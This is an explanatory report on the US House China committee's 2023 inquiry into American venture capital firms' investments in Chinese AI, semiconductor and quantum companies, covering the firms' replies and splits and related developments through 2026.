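# The House China Committee's 2023 Inquiry into US Venture Capital in Chinese AI and Chips

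## Why the committee wrote to the firms, and what it asked

In July 2023 a committee of the US House of Representatives began investigating American venture capital firms that had invested in Chinese technology. A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors and buys stakes in young companies, often adding advice and a board member. The committee wanted to know how much money and expertise these firms had supplied to Chinese companies in artificial intelligence (AI), semiconductors and quantum computing, and whether either had helped China's armed forces or its surveillance of minorities. It wrote to GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures and Walden International on 18 July and to Sequoia Capital in October. It published its findings in February 2024 as *The CCP's Investors*.

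The House Select Committee on the CCP is the usual short name for a committee whose formal title refers to strategic competition between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The House created it in January 2023. A House resolution, H. Res. 11, authorizes it to investigate the Party's economic, technological and security progress and its competition with the United States, and to recommend policy. In July 2023 its chairman was Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, was Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that Gallagher wanted data that would help Congress advance a bill to limit such investments. The committee continued after the inquiry and Gallagher's chairmanship ended. Its press release *Moolenaar* (2026), named after the present chairman, John Moolenaar, describes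 a December 2026 interview with the chief lawyer of the chip maker Nvidia.

### Venture funds and the law in 2023

In a venture fund, limited partners such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families supply the capital but do not choose the companies. General partners run the fund, pick the investments and take a share of the profit. An American university can therefore own a small stake in a Beijing start-up that nobody at the university has heard of.

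Firms active in China often had links to funds in two currencies. *Examining US Investments in China* (Navas and Gao, 2023) describes how dollar funds brought capital and resources to China's venture market during its early growth. Some US firms also set up renminbi funds, which let them invest in fields where China restricts foreign money. Although the two could be separate on paper, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that they often shared general partners, professional networks and a brand name, and that some renminbi funds raised money from American limited partners. This helps explain why the July letters asked about investments by each firm "or any affiliated investment vehicles or personnel".

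There was no general US ban on investing in Chinese AI or chip companies at the time. The restriction that the letters cite most often is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods and technology. It restricts exports, not investment, so an American fund could buy shares in a company that an American chip maker needed a licence to supply. Washington did forbid investment in a limited list of Chinese companies, but most of those were publicly traded, and venture firms mainly buy into private ones. Goldman Sachs and Sequoia's Chinese affiliate broke no law when they backed the AI company 4Paradigm, according to the Bowling Green Daily News' *Biden administration concerned about U.S. investments in Chinese tech companies*. According to testimony to Congress that the Atlantic Council published, export controls can stop technology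 from reaching China, but they do not cover the intangible help that comes with venture money.

Members of Congress had drafted bills to screen outbound investment, but none had passed. The Biden administration was preparing an executive order, which the president signed that August.

### The study behind the letters

The committee took its figures on the four firms' AI deals from a study by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong, published in February 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Weinstein and Luong searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding rounds, for US participants in Chinese AI companies' rounds between 2015 and 2021. They found 167 American investors in 401 deals, or 17 percent of the 2,299 deals in the data. Of those 401 deals, 91 percent were at the venture stage, when a company is young and a well-known backer can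 matter most.

The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, or 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised in those years. Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* mistakenly treated the $40.2 billion as American money. The US share is unknown, as Weinstein and Luong said. Crunchbase records how much a company raised in a round and who took part, but, as CSET's *In & Out of China* explains, it does not show how much each investor contributed. For instance, 4Paradigm raised $700 million in the round that Goldman Sachs and Sequoia's affiliate joined, and the whole amount is counted under "deals with US participation", however much of it the Americans supplied.

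The study also ranked the American investors by number of deals. The table here shows the top ten, as reproduced by the law firm Winston & Strawn in *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of U.S. Venture Capital Firms* (2023), with a last column added to show which firms the committee wrote to.

| Investor | Deals in Chinese AI companies | AI deals worldwide | Chinese share | Letter in July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
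| GGV Capital | 43 | 112 | 38% | Yes |
| SOSV | 38 | 284 | 13% | No |
| GSR Ventures | 33 | 62 | 53% | Yes |
| BlueRun Ventures | 20 | 24 | 83% | No |
| DCM Ventures | 16 | 35 | 46% | No |
| Qualcomm Ventures | 13 | 61 | 21% | Yes |
| Walden International | 12 | 31 | 39% | Yes |
| Intel Capital | 11 | 144 | 8% | No |
| HAX | 11 | 84 | 13% | No |
| GL Ventures | 11 | 12 | 92% | No |

Each letter quotes one of these figures. In its letter to GGV (2023), the committee cited the firm's 43 deals and noted that no other firm in the study had more. It cited at least 33 investments in its letter to GSR (2023) and at least 13 in its letter to Qualcomm Ventures (2023). In its letter to Walden (2023), it instead gave the Chinese share of the firm's AI investments, "at least 39 percent", which sounds more significant than 12 deals out of 31. CSET had revised the study on 16 February 2023 after receiving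 new information from Qualcomm. Reuters had already reported the figure of 13 two weeks earlier, in *U.S. investors have plowed billions into China's AI sector, report shows* (Alper, 2023), so the revision seems to have concerned something else.

The committee did not say why it wrote to these four firms and not the other six, and Winston & Strawn could not find a reason. The number of deals does not explain the choice, since SOSV, BlueRun and DCM all had more than Qualcomm Ventures or Walden. In every letter, the committee named a chip investment, AI investments, and some connection to a company on the Entity List or to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Those may have been the criteria, but the ranking does not show whether the other six firms would have met them.

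The ranking also does not separate makers of warehouse robots from makers of surveillance software. The study gave the committee little support on this point, since Alper reported that CSET had counted only one Chinese AI company with American funding that was developing applications for military or public safety use. The count must use a narrow definition, because Megvii and SenseTime both had American investors, and the US government had put both on the Entity List in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. Even so, the count suggests that most of the 251 companies did other work.

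### From military-civil fusion to a single company

The four letters share most of their text. They open with military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing the barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and business. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that this policy "ensures that no technology company in China is truly a private company". Gallagher had said much the same at a hearing on 13 July 2023, five days before the letters. The committee went straight from this to the conclusion that American investments in Chinese AI, quantum and semiconductor companies "directly contribute" to human rights abuses and military modernisation.

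To support this, the committee named four AI companies, Yitu, Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, which the *New York Times* had linked to the profiling and tracking of Uyghurs. China's government has denied the allegations of abuses against Uyghurs. The committee also listed military uses of AI, including autonomous vehicles, satellite image analysis, war games and logistics. It was concerned about chips because AI and quantum computers depend on them, and about quantum computing because it might help detect stealth aircraft and submarines or break codes. In its letter to GSR, the committee added that the deals risked giving China American know-how as well as money.

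These examples show only that some Chinese companies have served the police or the army. For the others, the committee relied in its letters on the policy alone. Winston & Strawn, explaining the letters to investors, wrote that the committee was treating every Chinese company as the equivalent of a state-owned one, whether or not it had ever worked with the government or the military.

In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024), who co-wrote the study, describes several ways the Chinese state can influence a non-state company. It can take a stake, pay subsidies, sign contracts, or signal which industries it favours and leave investors to follow. A subsidiary of a state-owned electronics group held 36 percent of the facial recognition company Hikvision, and in 2020 the PLA gave 4Paradigm a contract for software to support decisions and human-machine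 teamwork. An investor or official can look for such ties, which some companies have and others may not. Luong also says the state's reach is limited. Subsidies and state-backed investment funds suffer from corruption and waste, and some regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies to invest in. Despite financial incentives to stay at home, 252 Chinese companies were trading on the main US stock exchanges in 2023.

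A more modest version of the committee's argument is more convincing. In its final report, the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that start-ups with a civilian purpose "may be leveraged for military ends" later. This claim about risk is reasonable, because AI software is easy to adapt and an investor cannot take back years of advice once a company finds a new customer. But the risk differs from company to company. It would justify asking hard questions about each investment, but it does not show that all of them "directly contribute" to repression.

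Weinstein told Nikkei Asia that Chinese AI companies "are going to find the money regardless" and that the name of an American backer was worth more to them than the money. Luong gave the example of Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company that received money from a state-backed Zhuhai venture firm after Intel Capital invested. If they are right, the committee had more reason to worry about the reputation, contacts and advice that came with American investment than about the money itself.

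### What the committee asked

The committee introduced its questions by arguing that no Chinese technology company is truly private. The questions were more careful than that argument, because the committee asked at length about each company's ties to the state, and there would be little point in asking if none were truly private.

The committee first asked each firm to name, in English and Chinese, every AI, semiconductor or quantum computing company it had invested in that was based in China or had significant operations there, and to identify the operating business behind any holding company. It also asked for the amount and date of each investment, which would fill the main gap in the Crunchbase data. For each company, it asked what business or management advice the firm had given, whether the firm or its staff could control or influence the company, and what the firm had considered when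 deciding to invest, including anything about national security or human rights.

The committee next asked about each company's ties to the state. It asked whether the company had received money from a state-owned or state-backed body, and whether any such body was a shareholder when the American firm invested. It also asked whether the company had a Party committee, sold to the government or worked with it, or aligned its research with official priorities. For these questions, the committee wanted copies of all related documents and correspondence as well as answers. In three of the letters, it also asked how the firm told its limited partners about investment decisions and risks in China, and which limited partners lived in China or managed money for Chinese state entities.

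The letter to Qualcomm Ventures leaves out the questions about limited partners. The committee did not say why, but the likely reason is that Qualcomm Ventures is the investment arm of a chip company, whereas the other three are independent firms that raise money from outside investors.

The rest of the letter asked about the firm itself rather than the Chinese companies. The committee requested the firm's internal policies for investing in China and evidence of how it ensured that investments complied with US law. It asked which risks the firm considered before investing in a Chinese company, and whether any employee or outside consultant had raised concerns about human rights, national security or reputation, or had objected to an investment. Finally, it asked how the firm had responded, or would respond, to the US government putting one of its companies on a sanctions or trade restriction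 list, as had already happened to some firms.

The committee gave the firms two weeks to answer, until 1 August 2023, and asked them to preserve all paper and electronic documents on the subject. It sent requests rather than subpoenas, which would have legally compelled the firms to hand over evidence, and its letters mention no penalty for not answering. Answering also carried a risk. Winston & Strawn warned that the committee might pass what it learned to the agencies that enforce sanctions and export controls, and noted that the disk-drive maker Seagate had received a record export-control penalty in 2023 after a Senate committee's report on it.

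GGV declined to comment on the evening of 19 July, and the other three firms did not immediately respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *US House Committee Probes VC Firms' China Tech Investments* (2023). The news report *Congressional panel probes US firms' investments in China* reported that the committee called the inquiry the first in a series on the investment world's relationship with the Party. China's state-run newspaper China Daily, in *US venture capital firms feel pressure* (2023), presented the letters as an extension of Washington's pressure on Chinese technology and wrote of concerns about "politicization".

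## GGV Capital and Sequoia Capital, which split off their China businesses

GGV Capital and Sequoia Capital, two of the five firms the committee investigated, announced in 2023 that they would separate from their Chinese businesses. Both had worked in China since 2005 and had backed companies there that the US government later put on restriction lists. The committee called the separations "a step in the right direction" but doubted that they would stop American money from reaching similar companies.

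### GGV and Megvii

GGV had an unusually large presence in China for an American firm, with about half of its partners reportedly working there by 2014. In its July letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP named four companies that GGV had invested in. Megvii makes facial recognition software, and the other three design chips. Cygnus Semi's chips are for devices on 5G networks, Axera's are for AI, and Moore Threads' are graphics processors, which also suit AI computing. The committee made a specific accusation only against Megvii, writing that it "actively supports the surveillance of Uyghurs". It said only what the chip companies made and that Chinese firms had also invested in Moore Threads.

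According to the final report of the House Select Committee on the CCP, GGV invested between $15 million and $20 million in Megvii, starting in February 2019. The Commerce Department put Megvii on the Entity List later that year. Evidence of the company's work in Xinjiang was already public when GGV first invested. In 2017 Chinese media had described Megvii as an "official technical support unit" of a police video laboratory in the region, and a September 2018 article covered the launch of its "City Sky Eye 2.0" system at a police equipment fair there.

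GGV's investment memo, dated November 2018, is the strongest evidence against the firm. In it, GGV staff noted approvingly several times that Chinese government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, used Megvii's technology. They wrote that police and security uses of AI were seeing "explosion growth" as the government paid for urban surveillance projects. They did not list abuse of the technology among the risks. In the year GGV invested, about two-thirds of Megvii's revenue came from surveillance projects in China.

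GGV replied that it had not known of any such abuse as an investment risk at the time. It also told the committee that American investment banks had been preparing Megvii's stock market flotation at about the time GGV invested, and that Megvii's prospectus said the technology was for "civil purposes". The point about the banks is fair, since it suggests that other American firms saw nothing disqualifying in Megvii either. The prospectus is a weaker defence. If the banks were still preparing the flotation, GGV's partners probably decided to invest before the prospectus came out. Policing is also a civil purpose in the ordinary sense, so the phrase does not rule out the use the committee objected to. The memo shows that GGV knew the police were an important customer and saw this as a reason to buy, though it does not show that GGV knew what the police in Xinjiang were doing with facial recognition.

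GGV has since tried to sell its Megvii shares, but told the committee that few investors wanted them.

### GGV's other companies

GGV held some of its Chinese companies through renminbi funds set up in 2017. The funds were a separate legal entity, now called Jiyuan Capital, but a GGV managing partner oversaw them and at least two other partners worked for both the dollar and renminbi funds. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists Jiyuan as the investor in Moore Threads but doesn't give an amount. The Commerce Department added Moore Threads to the Entity List in October 2023, three months after the committee named it in the letter to GGV.

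GGV also made renminbi investments in two companies that advertised their military connections. It invested $5 million to $10 million in AirLook, a drone company that calls itself a "military-civilian integration enterprise", and $10 million to $15 million in NJTF, which makes software for shipbuilding and aerospace and has bid on at least one PLA project.

The committee's case on Alibaba, the e-commerce company, is much weaker. GGV invested $5 million to $10 million starting in 2003 and had sold its stake by 2012. The committee counts this among investments in companies that support the PLA or its contractors, but the evidence it cites is Alibaba's agreements with a state-owned arms maker and a military university, which date from 2017.

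GGV played a small part in the rise of TikTok. It invested early in Musical.ly, a video app, co-led two of its funding rounds and held a seat on its board. The Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly in 2017, with the support of the GGV partner who led the investment, and merged it into TikTok. GGV invested about $600,000 in ByteDance itself in 2020 and sold its entire stake in 2023.

### The October letter to Sequoia

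Sequoia had far more money in ByteDance and had already announced its split when the committee wrote to it on 17 October 2023. The committee therefore asked about the separation as well as the investments, and gave Sequoia until 1 November to reply.

Most of the letter concerns how closely the American and Chinese businesses had worked together. Sequoia had five regional entities, each with its own investment committee. The House committee understood, from material it did not publish, that about 20 percent of the general partners' share of the profit on each deal went to the top of the Sequoia group, which used it to pay senior partners across the group and to cover common costs. American partners therefore had a financial interest in Sequoia China's investments. A compliance office in Menlo Park, California, reviewed every deal before it went ahead to make sure it was legal in the United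 States. Since US law allowed nearly all such investments, the office had little reason to block them.

In the summer of 2022, Sequoia added a national security screen for new investments in Chinese quantum computing, semiconductor and aerospace companies. The committee complained that the screen did not appear to change how Sequoia China dealt with the dozens of companies in those fields that it had already invested in. The screen also did not cover AI, so it apparently did not apply when Sequoia China invested in Moonshot AI, a developer of large language models, in March 2023.

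The committee accepted that the split would reduce the flow of American advice to Chinese companies. Its main worry was that the split did not require American limited partners to leave. For most of Sequoia China's existence, 60 to 70 percent of its limited partners were American. The share had fallen to around half by 2023, but Americans were still the largest single source of its capital.

The committee also argued that the split could make American money harder to regulate. The executive order of that August directed the Treasury to ban some American investments in Chinese technology. The committee expected those rules to cover Sequoia China as long as it belonged to an American group. Once it became an independent foreign firm, it could make the same investments freely and drop the 2022 screen. American universities could still invest in its funds, because the Treasury's first proposal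 excluded many investments by limited partners. The committee concluded that rules would have to cover the money going into a fund as well as the fund's own purchases.

This argument is sound but incomplete. A limited partner's money can reach a Chinese chip maker whether the fund's manager is in California or Beijing. But the committee had also argued that American expertise and reputation were very valuable to Chinese start-ups. If so, the split removed something important, though how much is debatable. Founders in Beijing would still be dealing with the same people, including Neil Shen, who had led Sequoia China and kept his job and his contacts. The firm also kept its Chinese name, HongShan, which means "sequoia".

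The committee also feared that American technology might reach China through HongShan, which could invest more in Silicon Valley start-ups once it no longer had to avoid competing with Sequoia for deals. Its final report gave the example of Surreal, a maker of AI-generated video in which Sequoia China had invested $2.2 million from 2020. Surreal later moved to Los Angeles and now operates as HeyGen, so a Chinese firm had a stake in an American AI company.

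### What Sequoia China bought

The table lists the main AI investments for which the House Select Committee on the CCP published dates. The amount for ByteDance includes money from Sequoia's American business.

| Company | Amount | First investment | Listing | Exit as of February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $1.41 billion | March 2014 | None | None reported |
| 4Paradigm | about $81 million | March 2015 | Entity List, March 2023 | None |
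| DJI | $36 million | August 2014 | Treasury list, December 2021 | 2019 and 2021 |
| BGI Tech | about $32 million | 2013 | Entity List, March 2023 | November 2020 |
| Moonshot AI | $30 million | March 2023 | None | None reported |
| Yitu | about $20 million | June 2014 | Entity List, October 2019 | None from the dollar investment |
| DeepGlint | almost $15 million | April 2014 | Entity List, 2021 | Spring and summer 2023 |

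Sequoia China first invested in each of the blacklisted companies at least five years before the blacklisting date shown, so a ban on investing in blacklisted companies would not have stopped any of those first purchases. The committee can fairly ask why the firm stayed invested afterward. It held its stake in DeepGlint, whose facial recognition software can pick out Uyghurs, for about two years after the blacklisting and sold once the shares were publicly traded. It kept its stakes in Yitu and 4Paradigm.

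4Paradigm's PLA contract establishes its military connection, but most of the $81 million invested in it may not have been American money. About $76 million was in renminbi, and Sequoia told the committee that its Chinese affiliate's renminbi funds had no American limited partners. If that is right, the only American money in 4Paradigm was in the remaining $5 million or so, which Sequoia China invested through a fund that did have American limited partners. The other $76 million was still invested under the Sequoia name. The whole DeepGlint investment, by contrast, came from a fund with American limited partners.

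ByteDance accounts for nearly half of the committee's $3 billion total, although it was not on any of the restriction lists the committee relied on. The committee argued that ByteDance had worked with Megvii and SenseTime, had welcomed the Xinjiang internet police onto Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in 2018, and had agreed in 2019 to help the Ministry of Public Security improve the police's image. It also cited leaked recordings of TikTok meetings as evidence that staff in China had repeatedly looked at American users' data. Most of this concerns propaganda and privacy. The committee's evidence of military ties is slight, consisting of ByteDance's founding role in a state-backed AI institute and its research with universities linked to the PLA.

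Sequoia did more than fund ByteDance. Shen sat on its board, and in 2020, while the US government was investigating TikTok, the Sequoia partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed American officials for a solution that would let the app keep operating. This is the committee's clearest example of an American investor giving a Chinese company help that a Chinese investor could not easily have provided.

The committee considered generative AI critical to national security and wanted the United States to keep its lead, so it included Moonshot AI. It did not accuse the company of working with the police or the PLA.

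### Did the inquiry cause the splits?

Sequoia announced its split in early June 2023 (Mulrenan 2023, *Investment*). This was about six weeks before the committee sent its first letters and four months before it wrote to Sequoia, so the letters cannot have caused the decision, though other pressure from Washington may have. The committee noted that the announcement came ahead of an expected executive order on investment, and that neither business had explained its reasons.

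GGV's timing is more suggestive of a link to the inquiry. It received its letter on 18 July and announced its split on 21 September, with completion due by the end of March, according to Bloomberg's *GGV Capital to Split Into Two Firms, Following Sequoia* (2023). The committee wrote in its final report that the decision came "shortly after the launch" of its investigation, but GGV told the committee that its approach to China had been changing since 2018.

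GGV's descriptions of itself show little sign of that change. In 2018 one of its managing partners said that, unlike other American venture firms, GGV was "one fund" across the two countries. GGV was still promoting itself this way in January 2023, when it gave a presentation to Rhode Island's public pension fund. That presentation, GGV Capital's *The Partner of Choice for Entrepreneurs Globally* (2023), advertises "one core team across U.S. and Asia" and $9.2 billion under management. GGV may have become more cautious about particular investments after 2018, but a firm about to divide would have had little reason to promote its unity to a pension fund.

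So GGV probably decided to split during 2023, but the letter was not necessarily the cause. Sequoia had announced its own split in June, and President Biden signed the executive order on 9 August, after GGV received the letter and before it announced its split. Any of these could have persuaded the partners, and the letter may only have hurried a decision they were already considering. Fortune's *Jenny Lee*, a profile of one of GGV's leaders, gives geopolitical tension as the reason and Congress's scrutiny as an example of it. The evidence doesn't support a much more specific explanation.

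### How the firms replied to the report

When the report came out on 8 February 2024, GGV said it had complied with all applicable laws and would become two independent firms by the end of March, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers accuse VC firms of funding Chinese military-linked firms* (2024). GGV had only announced the split in 2023, although the committee wrote that it "spun off" its China business that year.

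A Sequoia spokesperson told Reuters that the American, Chinese and Indian businesses had been fully independent since 31 December 2023, three months ahead of schedule. The spokesperson said Sequoia took national security seriously and had always had processes to ensure it followed US law. HongShan did not respond. China's embassy in Washington said that using national security and human rights as a pretext to restrict investment would harm free trade and global supply chains.

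Neither firm's statement addresses the committee's main complaint, which was that the law allowed these investments. Their replies during the investigation were more relevant. GGV said that it had invested "during an era of optimism lasting about 15 years", and Sequoia said that US government policy had encouraged businesses to invest in the region when the firm entered China. The committee agreed in its report that Washington had encouraged such investment. This is a good defence of Sequoia China's purchases in 2006 or 2014, but a weaker one of GGV's investment in Megvii in 2019.

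### The successor firms

GGV completed its split on 29 March 2024. According to GGV Capital, its two successors are Notable Capital, which is based in Silicon Valley and invests in the United States, Israel, Europe and Latin America, and Granite Asia, which is based in Singapore and invests across Asia, including China, and Australia. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jenny Lee and Jixun Foo lead Granite Asia. Foo was one of the two partners to whom the committee had addressed its letter. Granite Asia has since begun to expand from venture capital into private credit, or direct lending to companies.

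HongShan is much larger, managing about $55 billion according to Caproasia's *China $55 Billion Venture Capital & Private Equity Firm HongShan Capital Group* (2026). In 2026 it raised $3 billion for a continuation fund, which takes over investments from a manager's older funds so that the manager can hold them longer.

American limited partners are very probably still paying for some of HongShan's investments. HongShan raised $8.8 billion for new technology investments in 2022, while it was still part of Sequoia and taking money from Americans. In *Neil Shen's HongShan Is Slow to Deploy Its $9 Billion Capital*, Yang and Osawa reported in 2025 that it was spending this money slowly and looking for deals outside China. Limited partners usually commit to a fund for about ten years and provide the cash as the manager finds companies to invest in. An American endowment that committed money in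 2022 would therefore still be funding new investments, unless it had sold its stake.

It is less clear how much new American money HongShan has attracted since the split. In China, it closed a renminbi fund in 2024 backed by the Hangzhou city government and by private and state-owned insurance companies, according to TechNode Global, although the fund was smaller than the 2022 dollar fund. HongShan's slow spending suggests that the committee's fear that the newly independent firm would pour American money into Chinese technology had not come true by 2025.

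### Moonshot AI and Moore Threads in late 2026

Moonshot AI has become one of China's leading AI companies. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best from Anthropic and OpenAI and whose release set off a fall in technology shares. *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) put the company's value that month at US$35 billion (the figure in the title is in Singapore dollars). A White House official accused the company of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, the export controls failed to keep those chips from a company that an American firm's affiliate helped start.

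By October another funding round had valued Moonshot at about $50 billion, and the company was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026). HongShan is still an investor, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026), and Goldman Sachs is among the banks arranging the sale. To satisfy Chinese regulators, Moonshot had to give up its overseas holding company and move its legal home to China. Dollar funds have commonly invested in Chinese start-ups through such holding companies, so Beijing is now also changing the terms on which foreigners can own a company like Moonshot.

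Moore Threads went public in Shanghai in December 2025, two years after the US put it on the Entity List. Its shares rose 425 percent on the first day, to about 600 yuan. They had fallen to 415 yuan by 7 September 2026, when early shareholders became free to sell, but the company was still worth nearly $30 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker's First Share Unlock*.

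The newspaper 上海证券报 (Shanghai Securities News), in *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026), reported that Moore Threads had revenue of 3.29 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, about four times as much as in the same period of 2025. The company made a small profit but would have lost 131 million yuan without one-off items, and it spent 3.3 billion yuan more cash on its operations than it took in.

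Units of Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan had joined the ten largest holders of its freely traded shares by the end of September. Together they held about 1.76 million shares, worth roughly $109 million at the 7 September price.

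## Walden International, Qualcomm Ventures and GSR Ventures

The other three firms had not announced such a split when the committee published its findings in February 2024, and all three had offices in China.

### Walden and SMIC

Lip-Bu Tan founded Walden International in San Francisco in 1987. It has put more than $5 billion into over 600 companies and made more than 100 investments in China, according to Fortune (2025). In its July letter to Tan, the House Select Committee on the CCP named five Chinese companies. Intellifusion makes facial recognition software, Biren designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures chips for other companies. The committee cited Walden's investments in the other two, Jingneng Microelectronics and Qingchun Semiconductor, in December 2022 and April 2023 as evidence that the firm was still investing.

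SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's largest contract chipmaker. According to the final report of the House Select Committee on the CCP, Walden first invested in 2001, about a year after SMIC's founding, and put in more than $50 million in all. At least one of the funds it used had American limited partners. Tan sat on SMIC's board from 2001 to 2018 and received hundreds of thousands of dollars in pay and stock options. Walden's funds sold their shares in June 2013 and in January 2021, a month after the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List.

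The committee called American money and expertise "foundational" to SMIC. That claim is more convincing about the expertise than the money. Chip factories cost far more than $50 million, and SMIC later received billions of dollars from the Chinese state. A director with Tan's experience was harder to replace. For part of his time on the board, he also ran Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip design software. He has said that he advised another Walden company, the chip equipment maker AMEC, on strategy and helped it find customers and shareholders.

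Walden regarded Chinese government support as an advantage. It cited the priority China's Five Year Plan gave semiconductors in its memo on SMIC, and listed state support and tax benefits as a "pro" in a 2004 memo on AMEC. Many investors would have reasoned the same way, because a state-backed company is less likely to run out of money.

Walden also partnered directly with the Chinese state. In 2011 it joined government bodies in creating what Chinese media called the country's first semiconductor fund. In 2017 it set up a $500 million chip fund with China Everbright, a state-owned asset manager, and in 2018 it apparently set up another with China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned supplier to the PLA. In 2022 it agreed to set up a chip fund with a Guangzhou investment group. The committee usually had to rely on military-civil fusion to connect a private company to the Chinese state,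 but in these deals the state was Walden's partner. The committee estimated Walden's chip investments at $833 million or more.

### Intellifusion, SJSemi and Biren

Walden invested about $66 million in Intellifusion between 2018 and February 2020. A Walden investment director had reportedly come across the company at a 2016 road show and been "deeply impressed", partly by its focus on police uses of facial recognition. In 2017 Intellifusion won an award for security companies in Xinjiang. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in June 2020 over human rights abuses in Xinjiang.

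Walden's investment memo is more damaging than GGV's memo on Megvii because it listed Intellifusion's expansion into Xinjiang as a "pro", whereas GGV's staff had praised police work in general. It listed competition from Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu as a con. Walden therefore knew where Intellifusion was selling and to whom, although the memo doesn't prove Walden knew how the police used the software. Walden made the investments in renminbi, and the House Select Committee on the CCP did not say how much of the money came from Americans.

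SJSemi is the committee's clearest example of an American firm investing in a company that was already on a restriction list. It began as a joint venture between SMIC and another Chinese chip company, and the Commerce Department added both SJSemi and SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020. SMIC transferred its shares to other Chinese owners in April 2021, so SJSemi was no longer a SMIC affiliate in the ordinary sense, but it remained on the list. Walden invested $35 million that October and still held the stake in February 2024.

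The purchase was apparently legal, because the Entity List limited what American companies could supply to SJSemi but not whether they could buy its shares. The Treasury keeps a separate list that bans investment, as Reuters explained in an April 2025 investigation carried by Business Day. Qualcomm's venture staff had supported an investment in SJSemi in 2015. Qualcomm stopped exporting to the company after the listing, but Walden could still start funding it. A ban on investing in companies on the Entity List would have stopped Walden's purchase, though it would have come too late for Sequoia China's first purchases.

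The committee did not say how much Walden invested in Biren, but it said Chinese and Russian state funds had also backed the company. The Commerce Department put Biren on the Entity List in October 2023, three months after the letter. Biren went public in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026 and by July was seeking another $900 million, mostly to develop the business and mass-produce its next chips (Cao, 2026, *China's Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia*).

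Biren's revenue has since grown about twentyfold in a year, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%*. It must have started from a low base. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* attributes some of the growth to US export controls, which have left Chinese chipmakers with less competition from Nvidia and AMD. The controls can also hurt Chinese chipmakers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that people in the industry think a further US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, could temporarily disrupt the supply of AI chips in China.

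### Lip-Bu Tan at Intel

Tan became chief executive of Intel in March 2025 and remained Walden's chairman. Intel has a $3 billion contract to make chips for the US Defense Department, so his Chinese investments attracted much more attention than they had in 2023.

The committee had looked at what Walden's funds bought, while Reuters looked at Tan's wider holdings, including two Hong Kong holding companies. Reuters found in corporate filings that he controlled more than 40 Chinese companies and funds and had minority stakes in over 600 through investment firms he managed or owned. He had invested at least $200 million in Chinese manufacturing and chip companies between March 2012 and December 2024. At least eight of the companies he invested in had links to the PLA, and Walden owned 20 companies and funds jointly with Chinese government funds or state-owned enterprises.

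The figure of 600 is much higher than other published counts. Fortune put Walden's Chinese investments at more than 100, and the committee counted about 140 in semiconductors alone. Reuters may have included many stakes that Tan held indirectly through other funds. Its article, as carried by Business Day, also mentions $161 million that the committee found in six Walden investments with military links. This amount is the sum of Walden's entries, including SMIC, in the committee's table of chip companies. Some of the same money may be in Reuters' $200 million, so adding the two amounts could count it twice.

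Reuters did not find that Tan had broken the law, and found no evidence that he was directly invested in any company on the Treasury's list. A source told Reuters that he had sold his positions in China, but Chinese databases still listed many as current. The latest sale Reuters could identify was in January 2025, when a Walden fund exited Ningbo Lub All-Semi, which supplied chips to Chinese defence firms. Intel declined to discuss his investments, but said he had filled in a disclosure form and that it handled potential conflicts appropriately.

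In August 2025 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, wrote to Intel's chairman to ask whether Tan had sold his interests in Chinese chip companies with reported links to the Party and the PLA, according to Fortune. He also raised Tan's time at Cadence, which had pleaded guilty the week before to violating US export controls. CBS News reported that the indictment did not name Tan. On 7 August, two days after Cotton's letter, President Trump wrote that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately".

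Intel answered that Tan and its board were "deeply committed" to American security interests. CRN Asia's *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan defends integrity* reported that Tan told employees there was "a lot of misinformation" about his past at Walden and Cadence and that Intel was giving the administration the facts. In these replies, neither Intel nor Tan said what he had sold. Fortune cited a person familiar with the arrangement who said Tan had agreed to sell his Chinese holdings when he joined Intel in March. If so, the claim that he had sold them by April is doubtful, because stakes in private companies are hard to sell quickly, as GGV found with Megvii.

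Tan met Trump at the White House on 11 August. He later described the dispute in a podcast interview, and 张 published a Chinese transcript of it, *陈立武：英特尔的目标是“5-10年10倍”*. Tan recalled telling Trump that he was born in Malaysia, grew up in Singapore, graduated from MIT and had lived in the United States ever since. Trump praised his "amazing story" and backed off, according to Fortune.

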